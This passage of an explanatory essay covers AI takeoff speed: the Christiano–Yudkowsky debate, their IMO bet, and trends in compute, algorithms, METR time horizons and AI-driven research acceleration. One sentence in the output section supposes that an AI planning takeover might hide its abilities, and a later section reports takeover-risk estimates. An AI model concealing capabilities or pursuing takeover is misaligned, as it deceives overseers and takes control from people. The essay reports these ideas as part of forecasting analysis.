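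Yudkowsky agrees that this difference in selection should change the path somewhat. But he argues that evolution shows a modest change to a brain can add ability in many fields at once, so AI researchers might come across a similar change. The example establishes that such designs exist, but it is much weaker evidence about whether developers will find one before less general systems become valuable, because it is a single case produced by a very different process.

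### Output might not show it

Christiano's test also assumes that powerful AI will raise output before it does anything more drastic. Yudkowsky instead expects growth to stay near its usual rate until AI kills everyone. He argues that regulation already limits much of the economy more than a lack of ideas does. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but approval takes far longer. Similarly, the company that ends the world might already have the technology for a true self-driving car, with regulatory approval still a few years away. Astral Codex Ten adds that an AI system planning to take over might hide its abilities, so they wouldn't show up in economic figures either.

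Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would block improvements to factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips. But he accepted that takeoff would probably be abrupt if people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

Kokotajlo's case against using world output does not depend on AI progress being discontinuous. He argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, is what matters for safety. New AI abilities could cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but after different delays. A new product must spread through the economy before it affects world output, while an AI system seeking power only has to overcome its opponents.

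Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still close to its old trend. It accelerated strongly only in the 19th century. Kokotajlo warns against relying on this analogy. He also reports that Christiano still expects output to accelerate first, because AI products will spread much faster than earlier technologies. Kokotajlo would judge the speed of takeoff partly by whether there are early warnings, whether people recognise the danger and whether several groups have comparable AI. These are harder to measure than output, but they bear more directly on whether anyone could respond in time.

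### Thresholds and feedback

Yudkowsky also argues that a small improvement can have an enormous effect once AI helps to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If one fission starts a chain of 10,000 generations, the expected number in the last generation is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

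1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

The factors differ by only 0.2%, but the results differ by a factor of nearly 500 million. AI self-improvement might likewise die out below some level of ability and compound above it.

Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. When it overtakes human researchers, it will be only about as fast as they are, so progress will still be at a human pace. He gives a possible sequence in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year, and the takeoff would be extremely fast but still continuous.

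The chain reaction calculation leaves out how long a generation lasts. With a factor of 1.001, the number of fissions doubles every 693 generations. That takes 0.7 seconds if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but 58 years if each generation is a research project lasting a month. A threshold can therefore turn gradual improvement into self-sustaining growth without making that growth sudden. A sudden takeoff would also require AI to have very short cycles of improvement or to pass the threshold by a wide margin.

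### When the product does the research

The same issue arises for any trend whose product can speed up the research behind it. Yudkowsky discussed this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report included in the book of the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he challenges Kurzweil's expectation that Moore's law would continue at its usual pace after machines surpass human intelligence. He asks whether researchers who think a million times faster than people, and so fit a year of thought into 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to develop the next generation of chips. If they needed only thought, they would take about 47 seconds. They would also have to wait for experiments and new factories, so the actual time would be much longer, but there is no reason for it to remain at a year and a half.

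Moore's law also depended on a growing number of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend looked steady because the number of researchers grew about as fast as the difficulty of the work. Progress would have slowed if the number of researchers had stopped growing.

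A rough calculation shows how these two effects compete. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 43 years, while density doubled 21 times, so each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. If chips did all the research and each doubling of density also doubled research capacity, each doubling would take only 57% as long as the one before (1.14/2). Starting from a two-year doubling, infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total.

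Bloom and colleagues found that difficulty rises much faster for the American economy as a whole. They estimate that each doubling of productivity takes roughly eight times as much research effort as the last. If research capacity only doubled each time, every doubling of productivity would take about four times as long as the one before, and growth would slow toward zero.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that past trends are a poor guide once AI starts doing the research, and Bloom and colleagues' findings imply that extra research may yield less and less progress. Neither is enough to predict an explosion or a slowdown, because the outcome depends on how quickly AI research gets harder and how much the need for computing power and experiments holds it back. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes the more cautious view that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff.

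### Choosing which trend to extend

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky objects to an earlier step, choosing a trend and the level it must reach. His main target is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up or the computation performed by all of evolution. She then extended trends in computing prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when someone could afford that much computation. Her median date was around 2050.

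Yudkowsky replied that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is little guide to the amount the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict machines with human-level intelligence by about 2010. The trend in computing power held up fairly well, but the prediction failed because that much computing power was not enough by itself. A forecaster can get a date from a smooth trend only after choosing the level it must reach, and Cotra's comparisons gave levels that differed by many orders of magnitude.

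Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, replied that much of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. He valued the estimates mainly as a rough upper limit. If developers could eventually afford to build such AI by a very wasteful method, a better method would only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable argument against very late dates, but it gives up much of the precision that makes trend extrapolation attractive. It also concerns when AGI will arrive, and a forecast of that date could be right whether the last steps were gradual or sudden.

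### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for predictions that would distinguish their views before takeoff, but they had trouble finding any. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano later offered a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of world growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win such a bet before 2045 only when the end of the world was already close.

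In November 2021 they did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six problems over two days. Christiano published the terms in February 2022:

| Prediction | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at an Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | 8% | More than 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem at one of them | 4% | No figure | No |

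Developers had to build the AI before the contest. Christiano clarified on the forecasting page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the AI would have 4.5 hours for each day's problems and get no partial credit. Yudkowsky had worded his prediction more loosely, saying that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved the same five problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for a gold medal, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Christiano confirmed that the gold-medal prediction had come true.

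Under Christiano's rule, the "hardest problem" was normally number 6. It was number 3 instead if number 6 was geometry, or if number 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and number 6 was algebra. In 2025 the rule selected number 6, a combinatorics problem that neither model solved. In 2024 it selected number 3, because that was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. Google's AlphaProof solved number 6 that year but not number 3, and it took up to three days on some problems, far beyond the time limit.

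Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice Christiano's probability, so by their scoring the result should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. Christiano had said a gold medal would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, or somewhat less if AI still could not solve the hardest problems. He had also said in advance that the bet would reveal little about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in AI that proves theorems.

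According to Epoch AI, the result was also uninformative because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. The bet is therefore better evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress than that progress jumped. Two companies also reached the same score at the same contest, which looks more like the crowded field Christiano expected than like a lone group with a secret.

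### Continuity without safety

Christiano expects continuous progress, but he is not confident about the outcome. In November 2026, he began a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and that people would be unable to stop them. He put the chance at about 10% for the next year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). Gradual progress may give people some warning, but they still have to recognise it and act before more capable systems arrive.

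## Measurements of AI progress

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2021, the best-documented trend in AI was the growth of an input, the computation that developers used for training. Researchers have since built broader measures of what AI systems can do, and some of the trends in these measures have become steeper.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI found that it had doubled every 3.4 months in the largest training runs since 2012, or about 11-fold a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) examined 123 notable models dating back to the 1950s. It found that compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, roughly matching Moore's law, and about every six months in the deep learning era that followed. From late 2015, companies also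 trained a separate class of much larger models, whose compute doubled about every ten months. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

Differences between these growth rates compound quickly. Over six years, OpenAI's rate would multiply compute by about two million, while 4.5-fold annual growth would multiply it by about 8,000. The faster trend could not last long because chips improved much more slowly, so the rest of the growth had to come from higher spending. Spending is still rising fast. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it is only a rough guide to training compute.

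Developers usually keep the compute behind each model secret, so recent points on the trend are largely outsiders' estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that public estimates for its Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), had guessed three times that figure for one family of Claude models, and then halved the estimate of the chips used to train it. Nesov also pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's figure covered only "most" models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said many recent gains in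 ability came from better algorithms.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. To measure it, a researcher must compare models from different years, which is difficult because models soon reach top scores on each set of test problems, or benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

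score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with both. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, close to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

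Ho and colleagues then separated algorithms from compute by assuming that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with the same training recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, to produce the same gain, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The other 0.25 units a year correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold.

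The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The separate LLaMA families imply fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold gains, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The method would also underestimate algorithmic progress if outsiders increasingly overestimated the compute of newer models.

Another difficulty is that algorithms and compute may not be separate causes of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who measured its benefit only at the larger scale would credit the algorithm with a gain that also depended on having more compute. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow as well. Davidson thinks the distortion is small for companies that measure their progress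 every few months, because compute changes little in that time.

### Smooth error and sudden success

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and several co-authors found that loss falls as a power of compute, provided that developers choose the size of the model well:

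loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. This regularity lets developers forecast the loss of a large model from small ones, but a customer cares whether the model can finish a job. Suppose a job has ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
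| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of finishing rises from 11% to 60%. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better than the table shows, and the rise would be steeper for longer jobs.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", Jason Wei and colleagues' 2022 term for abilities that small models lacked and larger ones suddenly showed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and disappeared when partly correct answers earned credit. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into successes and failures, and the probability of success changed gradually with scale. A series with only one training run at each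 scale can therefore show a real jump even when the probability of success changes smoothly.

Extrapolating loss would also have missed much of the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for solving problems. Kaplan compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with o3's 149, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

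### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score is hard to translate into useful work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. Its time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable measurement, it uses an estimate.
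2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve for the probability of success against the human time.

With human time t, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, and if β were 1 it would be a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent may do much better on some than on others. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a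 program can score them.

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejected an S-curve, because growth had not slowed.

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 of the models again. Old estimates filled in the years before 2023:

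| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. They lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

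The change of pace also appears in other data. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that had none. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar 90% acceleration for its index, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering.

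The measure becomes less reliable as models improve, because once a model can complete nearly every task in the suite, the data cannot show how much further its ability extends. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

### Forecasting from a short record

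Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier forecast Yudkowsky had criticised, extrapolated this trend in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By February, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

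If the horizon did reach 100 hours, Cotra's January forecast was too low by a factor of four. That is a large error in hours but only about two doublings, or six to nine months of growth at the recent pace. The error came largely from not knowing which growth rate to extend. Starting from five hours, a year of growth gives 18 hours at the doubling time since 2019, 35 hours at the revised doubling time since 2023, and 87 hours at the doubling time since 2024.

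Under the error formula for a random walk with drift, a short record makes forecasts less certain because the drift has to be estimated from few changes. With six yearly changes, the error term for a forecast three years ahead is 3 + 3²/6, or 4.5, compared with 3 if the drift were known exactly. If a forecaster uses only the last two yearly changes to capture a recent acceleration, the error term rises to 3 + 3²/2, or 7.5. Starting later makes the trend more relevant if progress has sped up, but it makes the estimated slope much less certain.

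Some extrapolations of AI benchmarks have been fairly accurate. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on past data, then forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in November 2025. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to their capability scale in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, which began just as reasoning models appeared.

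By autumn 2026, METR needed harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented a new evaluation with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

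Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons on METR's scale, extrapolated from capability scores, with data on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio were constant, the doubling time would be the same on both measures, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

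### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI is now doing enough research to speed up its own development, these trends should become even steeper. The extreme case would be recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds its own successors. But research may also be getting harder, as with chips, and AI's help might then only keep a trend steady.

Anthropic's internal data suggest that its progress has sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining the data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times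 as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. The earlier period already included most of the acceleration of 2024, so this would be a further increase.

The main evidence concerns well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check what caused the speed-up, which is the part of the argument that matters most for takeoff. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

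Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive also has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses,

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

doubling progress through labor alone would take about 3.5 times as much labor. If experiment compute also doubled, twice the labor would be enough. Allowing for this growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. On this account, progress would speed up less if chips for experiments became scarce, however capable the AI researchers were.

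Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress might require the equivalent of ten times as much research labor, because algorithms are only one source of progress and labor is only one input to better algorithms. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

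However, reports from staff are weak evidence. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down, although the developers believed they had worked faster. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a follow-up suggested that newer models speed developers up, but it probably understated the benefit because some developers would not take part or left out tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Output is also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but METR estimates only about a twofold speed-up in capability.

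The apparent shape of the trend also depends on access to unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at a model called Mythos, with the usual rate of progress before and after it. Adding internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. The newest of these, from November 2026, scored well above Anthropic's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Forecasters who see only public releases may therefore learn of a change in the trend months after the developer does.
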